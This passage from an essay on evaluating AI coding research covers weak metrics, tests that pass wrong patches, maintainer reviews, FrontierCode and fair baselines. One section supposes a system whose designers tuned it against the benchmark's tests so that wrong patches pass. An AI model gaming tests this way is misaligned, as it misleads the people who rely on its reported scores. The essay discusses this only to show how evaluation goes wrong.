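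Only the second summary is correct. Many researchers use smoothed versions of BLEU that avoid scores of exactly zero, but the incorrect summary would still score higher.

Averaging scores over a whole test set does not always remove such errors. Roy and colleagues compared the metric scores of five summarisation techniques with people's ratings of the same summaries. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) reports that when two techniques differed by less than two points over the whole test set, none of the metrics reliably showed which one people rated higher. For larger differences, METEOR, which also matches synonyms and different forms of a word, became reliable, but *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023) points out that BLEU did not. A paper that reports a 1.5-point BLEU gain therefore gives readers little reason to think that anyone would prefer its summaries.

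People's ratings are also only a proxy, since developers read summaries to understand code. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* describes an earlier experiment in which generated summaries' scores on BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of word overlap, did not correlate with how well participants understood the code.

The metrics perform even worse on single outputs. *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025) compared BLEU with human scores for generated code reviews and found a rank correlation of 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The results for ROUGE and METEOR led to the same conclusion. METEOR can apparently help compare two summarisation techniques over a large test set, but a developer can't use it to judge whether a particular review comment is any good.

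Researchers still use text metrics because they take little compute and anyone can reproduce them. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022) found that other metrics match people's judgements of similarity better than BLEU, but still advises researchers to report BLEU so that readers can compare new results with old ones. Reporting it seems fine as long as nobody presents a small BLEU lead as the main finding.

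### One attempt or five

Tests check a program's behavior rather than its wording. They also let researchers score several attempts at the same problem with pass@k, HumanEval's metric, which is calculated as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). The fraction is the share of possible selections of k programs in which every program fails. If c = 3 of a model's n = 10 programs pass, there are 252 ways to choose k = 5 of the ten, and 21 of these contain only failed programs. Pass@5 was therefore about 0.92 in the earlier example, while pass@1 was 0.30. Calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ from the 30% success rate gives 0.83, but Chen and colleagues avoided that shortcut because its estimates are too low on average.

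A developer who sees one suggestion gets a working program 30% of the time, so quoting 92% would make the tool seem about three times as dependable as it is. If the developer tried the ten programs in random order, they would reach the first working one after (n + 1)/(c + 1) attempts on average, here 2.75, and would have to recognise that it works.

The higher figure is fair for a system that can check its own attempts. If a developer already has a trustworthy test, the system can run five patches against it and show only one that passes. The invented repair group could do this, since its system receives a failing test. But the group would need other tests to score the result, because a patch chosen for passing a test will pass it again.

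Reporting both pass@1 and pass@5 can also show how consistently a model solves each problem. A pass@1 of 30% could mean that the model solves every problem three times in ten, or that it always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. In the first case pass@5 is far above 30%, and in the second it is still 30%. Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) presents SWE-Gym-Verified, a set of 1,087 repair tasks with a record of repeated attempts at each. The model always solved 379 tasks, never solved 138 and sometimes solved the other 570.

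### Wrong code that passes

One HumanEval problem asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then turned them into a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The program passed because HumanEval's tests used inputs that happened to come out in order. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6].

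In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues released EvalPlus, a project that adds tests to existing coding benchmarks. They asked a language model for new test inputs, varied those automatically to make many more, and compared each program's output with that of a corrected reference solution. Their version of HumanEval has about 80 times as many tests as the original, and models' pass rates fell by up to 29% on it. Researchers still use the method on newer benchmarks.

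SWE-bench relies on tests that developers wrote to check their own fix, and a model's patch can go wrong in ways those developers never considered. In an early check called SWE-bench+, Aleithan and colleagues read the successful patches of an agent that used GPT-4. According to the summary in *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), they considered 31.1% of the passes suspicious because the tests were inadequate. In another 32.7%, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. Excluding both groups lowered the agent's score from 12.5% to 4.0%, and weak tests account for only about half of that drop.

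*UTBoost* (2025) automated the search for such patches by using a language model to write extra tests for each issue and running them on patches that had passed the original tests. It found that 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified had too few tests, even though developers had screened them all. It also found errors in the software that reads the test logs, which can record the wrong result however good the tests are. Across Verified and Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench problems, 345 patches had passed when they should have failed, according to *Rebuild Dossier*. Correcting these results changed 11 places in the Verified ranking and 18 in the Lite ranking.

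The average effect on scores was much smaller. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) puts the overestimate at roughly 2% on both sets. The two results are consistent because agents near the top of a leaderboard are often less than a point apart.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) also strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, then examined 100 patches that had passed the old tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 47 had wrong logic and broke in situations the original tests hadn't covered. Another 35 fixed the main case but missed edge cases, so a developer who merged one might believe the bug was gone until a user reported it again.

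### Correct code that fails

Added tests can reject correct patches. *SWE-ABS* inspected its new tests for all 500 problems and found that the tests for 53 of them (10.6%) required details specific to the reference patch, so a different but correct patch would have failed. It revised or removed those tests before reporting its results.

The tests that come with pull requests have the same weakness, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. OpenAI explains that a contributor and a maintainer may discuss a change at length and settle on a design before the contributor writes tests for that particular change. Nobody intended those tests to judge every possible solution, and the model never sees the discussion.

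A test suite should accept correct patches and reject wrong ones, but it can do one without the other. For example, a test that always fails rejects every wrong patch, but also every correct one. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) is a benchmark that measures both abilities in tests written by coding agents. Earlier benchmarks checked only whether a generated test fails on the buggy program and passes on the reference patch. *SWEPatchTest* runs the tests on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, each labeled correct or incorrect. A patch is labeled correct if it passes the official evaluation, so any mistakes in the official tests carry over to the labels.

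Some algebra shows when the two errors matter most. Let q be the share of a system's patches that are really correct, α the share of its wrong patches that pass and β the share of its correct patches that fail. Then

score = q × (1 − β) + (1 − q) × α.

Suppose α and β are both 10%. A technique that is right 40% of the time scores 42%, and one that is right 45% of the time scores 46%. The five-point difference shrinks to four, but the better technique still scores higher. Hardt's defence of rankings holds under this kind of error.

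Now suppose that no correct patches fail, but the techniques produce different kinds of wrong patches. Technique A is right 40% of the time, and 10% of its wrong patches pass, so it scores 46%. Technique B is right only 38% of the time, but 20% of its wrong patches pass, so it scores 50.4% and ranks above A. This could easily happen if B's designers developed it by repeatedly running it against the benchmark's tests.

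### People and models as judges

Someone who reads a patch can notice a missing case or a confusing name without writing a test for it. But human evaluation takes a lot of work, and researchers seldom do it, as *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (2024) notes. The paper proposes having a language model judge code summaries instead. A model can read thousands of outputs overnight and recognise that "counts users who are currently active" is a good summary.

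Model judges have biases that tests don't. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found in 2023 that model judges of chatbots tended to prefer longer answers, and that their choice could depend on which answer came first. The order bias is easy to correct by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time. The length bias is harder to correct, because a longer patch is sometimes more thorough. Some judges also seemed to favour their own answers, though Zheng and colleagues had too little data to be sure. If a judge does, a researcher who uses the same model to write and grade patches will overestimate the quality of the patches.

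Researchers can reduce these problems by requiring a counterexample for each patch the judge flags, meaning an input on which the patch misbehaves. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, models from two families looked for wrong patches among those that had passed the existing tests, without seeing those tests or the reference patch. The researchers then tried to confirm each suspicion with a counterexample. They turned the counterexamples into new tests and kept only those that the reference patch and every unflagged patch passed. This left 493 new tests for 143 tasks.

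Two of the researchers then judged 15 of the supposedly wrong patches without knowing the models' verdicts. One agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed that 12 were. The sample is small, but it suggests that even careful model judges may mark a fair number of acceptable patches as wrong. It also shows that two people can disagree about what an issue requires.

### What maintainers would merge

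Maintainers care about more than whether a patch passes tests. A correct patch can still be unwelcome if it duplicates a function the project already has, or is so hard to read that the next person to change it will introduce a bug.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified in 2026. It hired four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, all projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and reviewed it as they would any contribution, except that they didn't count missing tests against it.

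The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

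The maintainers' reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the issue at all. The last two are further examples of wrong code that passes the tests. Better tests might have caught them, but no ordinary test would have caught the poor code quality.

METR had done a smaller study earlier, in which its own staff reviewed one model's patches for 18 tasks. The later study is stronger because the reviewers maintained the projects and didn't know who had written the patches. But the models had only one try, while a human contributor usually gets comments and submits an improved version. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they would normally have, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations have since replaced.

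METR also found that the maintainers' scores had risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but that result is shaky. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is consistent with no difference. So there is good evidence that test scores overstated how many patches maintainers would merge, but not that the overstatement was growing.

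The study found little evidence of the opposite error, in which tests reject valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit found unfair tests far more often, but it covered only problems that OpenAI's model had repeatedly failed.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around whether maintainers would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) mentions METR's findings as part of the motivation. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for the first version, drawing on 36 projects they maintain and spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote down what a patch would need before they would merge it.

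Some of these criteria are blockers, which would stop a merge, and the rest concern desirable qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise

score = total weight of the criteria it meets / total weight of all criteria.

A patch scores 90% if it misses only a style criterion worth 10% of the weight, but zero if it misses even one blocker.

The score combines several kinds of check. Ordinary tests cover behaviour. Another check runs the agent's own tests against the original, broken code, where they should fail. Others limit which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model judges code quality against written instructions. For tasks with many valid solutions, a model can also adapt the reference tests to fit the agent's code, so that a different function name doesn't cause a failure. This reduces false rejections, but a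 model that adapts a test too loosely could remove the check that a bad patch should fail.

One task shows how much more these criteria require than tests do. The agent has to write a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the helper for the first line of long warnings and wrote the other lines directly to the error stream. The program's output was the same as if the model had used the helper throughout, so a test of the output would pass. The maintainer made this a blocker because if someone later sends warnings to a log file, only the first line of each long warning will go there.

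Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, covers 55% more projects than version 1.1 and has 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means doing what an agent should work out from the code without being told. For instance, if the prompt describes a bug in one place and a similar function has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

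At the launch, Cognition compared the scores of eight models on the old and new versions. Two weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, with a comparison that Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports. Together they give these results, with the drop between versions in percentage points:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Drop | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – | – |
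| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 22.7 | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 26.1 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 24.6 | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 | 44.2% |

At least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's patches clear the blockers, and the share is probably higher, because a patch that clears them can still score less than 100%. For example, if 60% of patches clear the blockers and those average 82%, the score is 49.2%. The 49.1% score is therefore not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge.

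The eight models in Cognition's comparison scored within 11 points of one another on the older version, but their scores span 28 points on the new one, and SWE-2 drops from third place among them to sixth. Cognition changed both the tasks and the criteria, so the scores don't show which change separated the models.

The eight-point difference between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon may also partly reflect how long each was allowed to work, since Fable 5.2 ran at its second-highest effort level and Gemini 4 Carbon at a medium one. But Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 scored lower at maximum effort than at the level just below, even though its average cost per task rose from $6.72 at high effort to $44.70 at maximum.

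### Whether richer scoring is worth the trouble

The obvious objection is that this takes too much work. At 40 hours per task, the first version of FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours of skilled work. Spending as long on each of the hypothetical repair group's 400 bugs would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years for one person. A university group can't do that, and a rule requiring it would limit this research to a few companies.

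The objection that code review is subjective is harder to dismiss. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had merged. Changed standards or missing context may explain some of those rejections, but others are probably just disagreement. Many competent C++ programmers would have accepted the `LOG_WARNING()` patch with a comment. Lu and colleagues admit that rubrics are subjective too, since a maintainer has to decide which criteria are blockers and how much weight to give each of the others.

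Cognition tests its rubrics to try to control this. Each task's author writes a deliberately bad solution and tries to get it accepted, then writes a valid solution unlike the reference and checks that it passes. They must also write four solutions of varying quality to confirm that the rubric distinguishes between them. Cognition reports a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but it did that analysis itself.

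Tests are also less objective than they look. A test that requires a particular function name enforces one developer's preference, just as a rubric would, but the preference is unstated. Unlike with a rubric, anyone can rerun the test and get the same result.

FrontierCode is weakest on reproducibility. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check whether the blockers are reasonable. Cognition also sells its own coding agent. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its page *FrontierCode 1.1*. It also notes that the models ran inside different agent software, such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so each score is for a combination of model and software. If the company behind a model judge updates or withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the old grading exactly.

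Researchers can add a second score and keep the tests, so none of this is a good reason to go back to tests alone. JetBrains Research suggests reporting a profile of results instead of a single number. Tests can remain the reproducible part of that profile. For the judged part, researchers can publish the patches, the instructions to the judges and every verdict, so that readers can examine any verdict they disagree with. If a model does the judging, people should check a random sample of its verdicts, and the model should come from a different family than the one that wrote the patches.

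The hypothetical repair group could run a version of METR's study. According to the tests, its new technique fixed 92 bugs and the older tool fixed 86, so there are only 178 patches to review. At 20 minutes each, that is about 59 hours of work for developers who know the projects. The developers shouldn't know which method produced a patch, and they should also review some of the original human fixes to show how strict they are. If they accepted 55 of the new technique's patches and 60 of the older tool's, the new technique would go from six bugs ahead to five behind.

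## Choosing baselines that could make the technique unnecessary

In 2016, Xu and colleagues trained a deep neural network to classify pairs of questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, as duplicates, directly linked, indirectly linked or unrelated. Their baseline was a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier that separates classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The network's F1 was 0.841, compared with 0.656 for the SVM.

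An SVM has settings that must be chosen, such as how heavily to penalise errors in training. Xu and colleagues mentioned tuning theirs but gave few details. In *Easy over Hard*, Fu and Menzies (2017) kept the same training and test data and used a simple algorithm called differential evolution to search for better values of four settings. It starts with 40 combinations, mixes them to make new ones and keeps whichever do better on data set aside for tuning. Tuning raised the SVM's score by 24.3 points to 0.899, a larger gain than the 18.5 points that readers of the 2016 paper would have credited to deep learning. The search took 10 minutes, while the network had taken 14 hours.

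Fu and Menzies couldn't rerun the network because Xu and colleagues had not released it, so they relied on its published scores and running time. More tuning might have improved the network too. Fu and Menzies say that no learner is best for every problem, and that their result is a reason to try the method that needs less computation first. A follow-up, *500+ Times Faster Than Deep Learning* (Majumder, Balaji and colleagues, 2018), grouped similar data and tuned a simple learner for each group. This method was over 500 times faster than the network, with an F1 within 2% of the network's.

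For techniques built on language models, the cheap alternative may be a newer model with no technique at all.

### One prompt against 35 techniques

Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Next Model?*, tested whether a single prompt to a newer model could replace the techniques in papers from ICSE 2026. They narrowed the papers down as follows:

| Papers that remained | Number |
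|---|---|
| All research papers at the conference | 321 |
| Those that propose an automated technique | 236 |
| Those that use a language model | 133 |
| Those with public code and data | 105 |
| Those with complete data that need no manual scoring or special software | 66 |
| Those with inputs small enough to afford | 47 |
| Random sample | 35 |

Salsabil and colleagues gave a language model each paper, along with at least one example of an input and its expected output, and asked it to write two prompts. The first described the task, the format and the example. The second also listed the steps of the paper's own method. They had used five papers to refine their instructions for writing prompts, but they checked only the structure of the resulting prompts and never tuned one to score better.

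They then sent each prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, with one call per input. The model had no tools and could not run its code or correct mistakes. Most of the original papers had used older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Stronger models came out during the study, so Salsabil and colleagues treat Sonnet 4.6's results as a minimum for what newer models can do.

They budgeted $15 per paper, which paid for the full dataset for 15 papers, 10% to 70% of it for 16, and 5% to 7% for the other four. For each paper, they wrote a program to reproduce its scoring and compared the prompt's score with the published score. Where they could afford only part of a dataset, the two scores come from different sets of inputs.

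The prompt did better than the paper's technique for 13 papers, did worse for 13 and had mixed results for 9. Salsabil and colleagues conclude that a single prompt can effectively replace between 37% (13/35) and 63% (22/35) of the techniques.

The upper figure is generous because it counts mixed results, where the prompt may have won on only one dataset or metric. One mixed result is for EchoFuzz, which looks for vulnerabilities in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). The prompt found all 111 vulnerabilities and EchoFuzz found 103, but the prompt also raised 176 false alarms while EchoFuzz raised none, so few auditors would accept the prompt as a replacement.

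The lower figure is also a little high. One of the 13 wins is over a repair technique tested in 11 programming languages. The prompt won in ten of them but lost in Java, where it scored 66% against the technique's 86%, so this is a mixed result by the study's own definition. Salsabil and colleagues also counted whichever of their two prompts did better, and for two of the 13 papers the other prompt lost.

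The selection of papers may also have favoured the prompt. Salsabil and colleagues dropped 19 papers because their inputs were too large, and a single call would probably do poorly on many of those. If it failed on all 19, the share of outright wins would fall from 37% to about 26%. But a tuned prompt, or a model that could run tests, might have won more often.

### Which techniques held up

Salsabil and colleagues sorted the techniques by strategy, and some techniques used more than one. Four strategies show the clearest differences:

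| Strategy | Prompt won | Mixed | Prompt lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and selection | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Structured reasoning | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Knowledge grounding | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Domain-specific processing | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Search and selection techniques generate several answers and choose one. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota's technique, which used small language models to judge generated programs, solved 61.9% of a set of Java problems, while a single prompt solved 78.9%. When a model's first answer is usually right, there is less to gain from choosing among several.

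Structured reasoning breaks a problem into steps for the model to follow. HoarePrompt uses it to decide whether a program is correct. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect, HoarePrompt scored 25.9, while the prompt it was compared with scored 65.7. Newer models often work through such steps without instructions.

Domain-specific processing uses rules or procedures made for one kind of problem. AdaRule, for example, translates English requirements into temporal logic, a formal notation for statements such as "the alarm eventually sounds". It writes guidelines for each dataset by comparing its translations with correct ones. AdaRule was right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for the baseline prompt. But the baseline didn't use those correct translations, so a fairer test would give the newer model the same examples.

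Knowledge grounding supplies facts that aren't in the input. One technique uses static analysis to help a model work out which parts of an incomplete program depend on one another. It achieved an F1 of 90.8, compared with 43.1 for the prompt baseline. As with single-function vulnerability detection, a better model can't make up for missing information, but it might run the analysis itself if it had the tools.

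Describing a paper's method to the model was not an adequate substitute for running it. Across 35 papers, the prompt with the method's steps did better for 12, worse for 14, and had mixed results for 9.

The results also varied by task. The prompt beat six of nine code-generation techniques outright but lost to seven of eleven bug-finding techniques. Contamination could explain part of this difference. The prompt beat every technique tested on HumanEval, which newer models have probably seen in training. The older models had probably seen it too, so it is unclear how much this favoured the newer model.

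### The missing combination

Salsabil and colleagues changed the model and removed the technique at the same time. To separate the two effects, researchers need four scores:

| | Simple prompt | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | A | B |
| Newer model | C | D |

The technique adds B − A on the older model and D − C on the newer one. The study compares C with B, and

C − B = (C − A) − (B − A).

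If the prompt wins, it therefore shows only that the newer model brought a larger gain than the technique had. Someone deciding whether to use the technique today needs to know D − C. Nobody has measured D for the Java example, where B is 61.9% and C is 78.9%. If D is also 78.9%, choosing among several programs no longer helps, but if D is 88%, it is still well worth doing.

The study's opening example has the same gap. Verus checks proofs that a Rust program meets its specification. AutoVerus writes these proofs using language-model agents, most of which each handle one type of error. Salsabil and colleagues report that AutoVerus solved 20% of a new benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 81% with a "single, straightforward prompt".

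Both figures come from *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025), which uses 849 proof tasks extracted from eight software projects. AutoVerus got its 20% with o4-mini, a much weaker model than Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 reached 81% starting from one short prompt, but it worked inside a generic coding agent, where it ran Verus about ten times per task and revised its proof after each error. Its first attempt was correct for only 3% of the tasks, so a single call of the kind used for the 35 papers would have done far worse.

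o4-mini solved 17% with the same sort of generic agent. For AutoVerus, A is 17%, B is 20%, C is 81% and D is missing. AutoVerus added only three points on this benchmark even with the older model, probably because its designers built it for much smaller programs.

Yang and colleagues did measure D for a successor to AutoVerus, which has about 15,600 more lines of code. They compared this custom system with the generic agent on four models:

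| Model | Generic agent | Custom system | Difference in points | Cost per task, generic | Cost per task, custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% | +24 | $0.8 | $0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% | +6 | $1.3 | $0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% | −6 | $6.7 | $1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% | −14 | $5.6 | $1.5 |

The custom system helped a lot at first but became a hindrance as the models improved. Comparing only B with C (41% with 81%) would have suggested that the newer model made the system unnecessary. That was correct here, but only the 67% result confirms it.

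Memorisation doesn't explain Sonnet 4.5's success. The model proved 83% of the tasks from one project, an operating system called Atmosphere, whose developers had not released their code when the model was trained.

The custom system probably held Sonnet 4.5 back by making it fix one error at a time. In one task, the model needed ten steps to find the proof and exceeded the system's 20-minute limit. With the generic agent, it added 53 lines at once and finished in two and a half minutes. The generic agent had no time limit, so the custom system's limit may account for part of the 14-point difference.

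The custom system also cost less, at about $2.20 per completed proof with Sonnet 4.5, against $6.90 for the generic agent. It proved 28 tasks that the generic agent did not, so the two together solved about 84%. Because Verus checks every proof, a developer could run the custom system first and send only the failures to the generic agent, without having to decide which system to trust.

### Does the advantage always shrink?

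Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) compared C with D for test generation in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* They took four tools whose creators had evaluated them with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and ran them on three newer models, which have since been superseded. Their baseline was a short prompt asking for tests that cover all of a method's code. Because the tools had a repair loop, the baseline had the same kind of loop, with up to five rounds in which the model saw its errors and tried again.

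They ran everything on six complete Java projects, half of which postdated the models' training. Line coverage is the share of the program's lines that the tests run:

| Method | Line coverage | Requests to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one method at a time | 49.95% | 11,815 |
| HITS | 42.43% | 16,735 |
| SymPrompt | 40.95% | 5,602 |
| CoverUp | 38.85% | 12,741 |
| TestSpark | 23.65% | 7,023 |

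The plain prompt also led on branch coverage and on the share of planted bugs that the tests caught. But SymPrompt used fewer than half as many requests, so it could still suit someone with a small budget. Konstantinou and colleagues made the plain prompt more efficient by applying it first to whole classes and then only to the methods that still had gaps in coverage. This raised coverage to 52.30% with 10,548 requests.

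Other evidence comes from comparisons of scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and controls what it sees. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved between 33.6% and 53.6% of issues, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%, although it covers just three scaffolds.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a test of three recent models, each with three scaffolds. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. The scaffold had more effect on the number of tokens (pieces of text) used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

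*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a different result on a benchmark for general assistants. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the data contradicted this. The choice of scaffold changed one Claude Opus model's accuracy by up to 28 points, and on the harder questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds.

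A scaffold can also change how a model goes about a task. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% of its answers from the text output of unmodified code when it used one scaffold and 21% when it used another. So researchers can't measure a technique's effect on one model and add it to another model's score, but have to test the technique with the second model.

### Techniques that help for a year

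AutoVerus was a real advance when it appeared. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it on 150 small proof tasks with GPT-4o. For the baseline, they prompted the same model repeatedly for up to ten minutes per task. The prompt summarised the instructions they had written for AutoVerus's agents and included the answers to four of the tasks. AutoVerus proved 137 tasks and the baseline proved 67. With 30 seconds per task, AutoVerus proved 81 and the baseline fewer than 40.

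Salsabil and colleagues say that AutoVerus lost its lead two months after publication, counting from the October 2025 journal version. But the AutoVerus paper had been public since September 2024, a year before Sonnet 4.5 came out. Anyone who needed Verus proofs during that year could have benefited from AutoVerus.

A technique that newer models outperform can still be useful with cheaper ones. The custom system raised Qwen3.5's score from 25% to 45%. Qwen3.5 is an open-weight model that organisations can run on their own computers, so a company that can't send its code to an outside provider might care more about that gain than about Sonnet 4.5's score.

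Some of the ideas also remain in use. In 2024, AutoVerus passed Verus's error messages back to the model, and the generic agents that later beat its successor depended on the same feedback.

Salsabil and colleagues are right that workarounds for one model's weaknesses make a poor long-term research programme. If a student spends two years on a technique that helps for six months, few people will have time to adopt it. But a workaround that takes a few weeks to build may soon save more work than it took. To judge whether a technique is worthwhile, readers need to know how much it improves results with each model, what it costs and which users can't switch to a better model.

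### Equal budgets

A technique that calls a model 20 times should beat a single call because it has more chances to succeed, so a fairer baseline is a simple method with the same budget. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) tested three such baselines on HumanEval. "Retry" calls the model again if its program fails the example tests. "Warming" does the same but makes the model's output more random each time, and "escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to stronger ones.

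Warming was about as accurate as the best of the complex agents. The agents Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. *AI Agents That Matter* found no earlier paper that had compared a new agent design with any of these three baselines on HumanEval. Researchers had therefore credited planning and reflection with gains that might have come from extra attempts.

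Matching the number of calls doesn't make a comparison fair if one method sends much longer prompts. Money is usually the best common unit, but prices change, so papers should report token counts as well. If one method is more accurate but costs more, a graph of score against budget is more useful than a single comparison.

Most papers don't give readers enough information to draw that graph. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Aleti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 177 ICSE papers from 2023 to 2025 whose experiments used language models. Only 18 reported monetary costs, 68 mentioned time and 89 described the hardware or other computing environment. Three gave the number of model calls, and none directly reported energy use. Among 57 authors who answered a questionnaire, spending on commercial models over the past year ranged from $200 to $50,000.

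Open models appeared in 76.8% of the papers and commercial ones in 59.9%, with some papers using both. The share that used only commercial models rose from 12.5% in 2023 to 26.7% in 2025. Once a company withdraws a commercial model, nobody can complete the older-model half of the two-by-two comparison unless the original researchers ran both the simple prompt and the technique on that model.

Williams and colleagues also checked whether each paper compared language models with at least one method that didn't use them. The share of papers that made this comparison fell from 84.4% in 2023 to 65.5% in 2024 and 56.7% in 2025. Some newer tasks may have no such method, but researchers can often build one, as Risse and colleagues did with word counts.

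### Five runs before claiming a gain

The invented repair group has compared its technique only with last year's tool. It could find out whether developers need the technique with five more steps:

1. Write the simplest prompt that states the task, and send it to the best model the group can afford. The prompt would contain the failing test and the faulty method and ask for a corrected version. If this does as well as the technique, developers may not need the technique.
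2. Run the technique's own model without the technique. The group removes the three past fixes from the prompt and keeps everything else the same. It can also try three randomly chosen fixes, to see whether their similarity to the bug matters.
3. Give both methods the same budget. If the past fixes triple the cost of a prompt, the plain prompt gets three attempts, and the system can use the failing test to choose among them.
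4. Include a method that involves no learning. For repair, this could be a tool that tries standard changes, such as adding a check for a missing value.
5. Repeat the second and third steps when the next model comes out. The results complete the two-by-two table.

Suppose the group gets these results, in bugs fixed out of 400, and that the technique costs the same as three plain attempts:

| Method | Current model | Next model |
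|---|---|---|
| Standard changes, no model | 35 | 35 |
| Plain prompt, one attempt | 84 | 118 |
| Plain prompt, three attempts | 95 | 127 |
| Last year's tool | 86 | 115 |
| New technique | 92 | 141 |

With the current model, the technique beats last year's tool by six bugs but trails three plain attempts by three bugs. With the next model, it beats the plain attempts by 14 bugs, perhaps because a stronger model can use the past fixes better. This is plausible because the fixes contain knowledge about the project that the model would otherwise lack. But by then, many developers may be using a coding agent that can search a project's history for similar fixes itself, and the group would need to compare its technique with that too.

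## Telling a real gain from noise and finding where it fails

The results in the invented repair group's comparisons differ by three or six bugs out of 400. Chance can easily produce differences of that size, and on a smaller benchmark a few problems change the score even more.

HumanEval has 164 problems, so each one is worth 0.61 percentage points. Nobody cares about those 164 problems in particular. They stand in for all the similar functions a programmer might want, and another 164 would have given a somewhat different score. If a system solves a share p of n problems, the usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error,

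√(p × (1 − p) / n).

For a system that solves 90% of HumanEval, the standard error is 2.3 points. An approximate 95% interval extends two standard errors each way, so the system's true success rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 95%.

### Comparing two systems problem by problem

Suppose system A solves 148 of the 164 problems and system B solves 152. B leads by 2.4 points, and a paper might call it the new state of the art. Since both systems took the same test, one can compare them on each problem:

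| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 144 | 4 |
| A fails | 8 | 8 |

Only the 12 problems on which A and B disagree can show which is better. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 8, in either direction, would be

p = 2 × [C(12,0) + C(12,1) + C(12,2) + C(12,3) + C(12,4)] / 2¹² = 2 × 794 / 4096 ≈ 0.39.

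Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 to call a difference statistically significant, so this lead is weak evidence that B is better. It also isn't evidence that the systems are equal, because the 95% interval for B's advantage runs from about −1.7 to +6.6 points. A benchmark would need roughly 470 problems for the same rates to reach significance.

Under this test, a gain of fewer than six problems from a single run can never be significant, because five wins and no losses give a p-value of 0.06, while six wins and no losses give 0.03. On HumanEval, six problems are 3.7 points.

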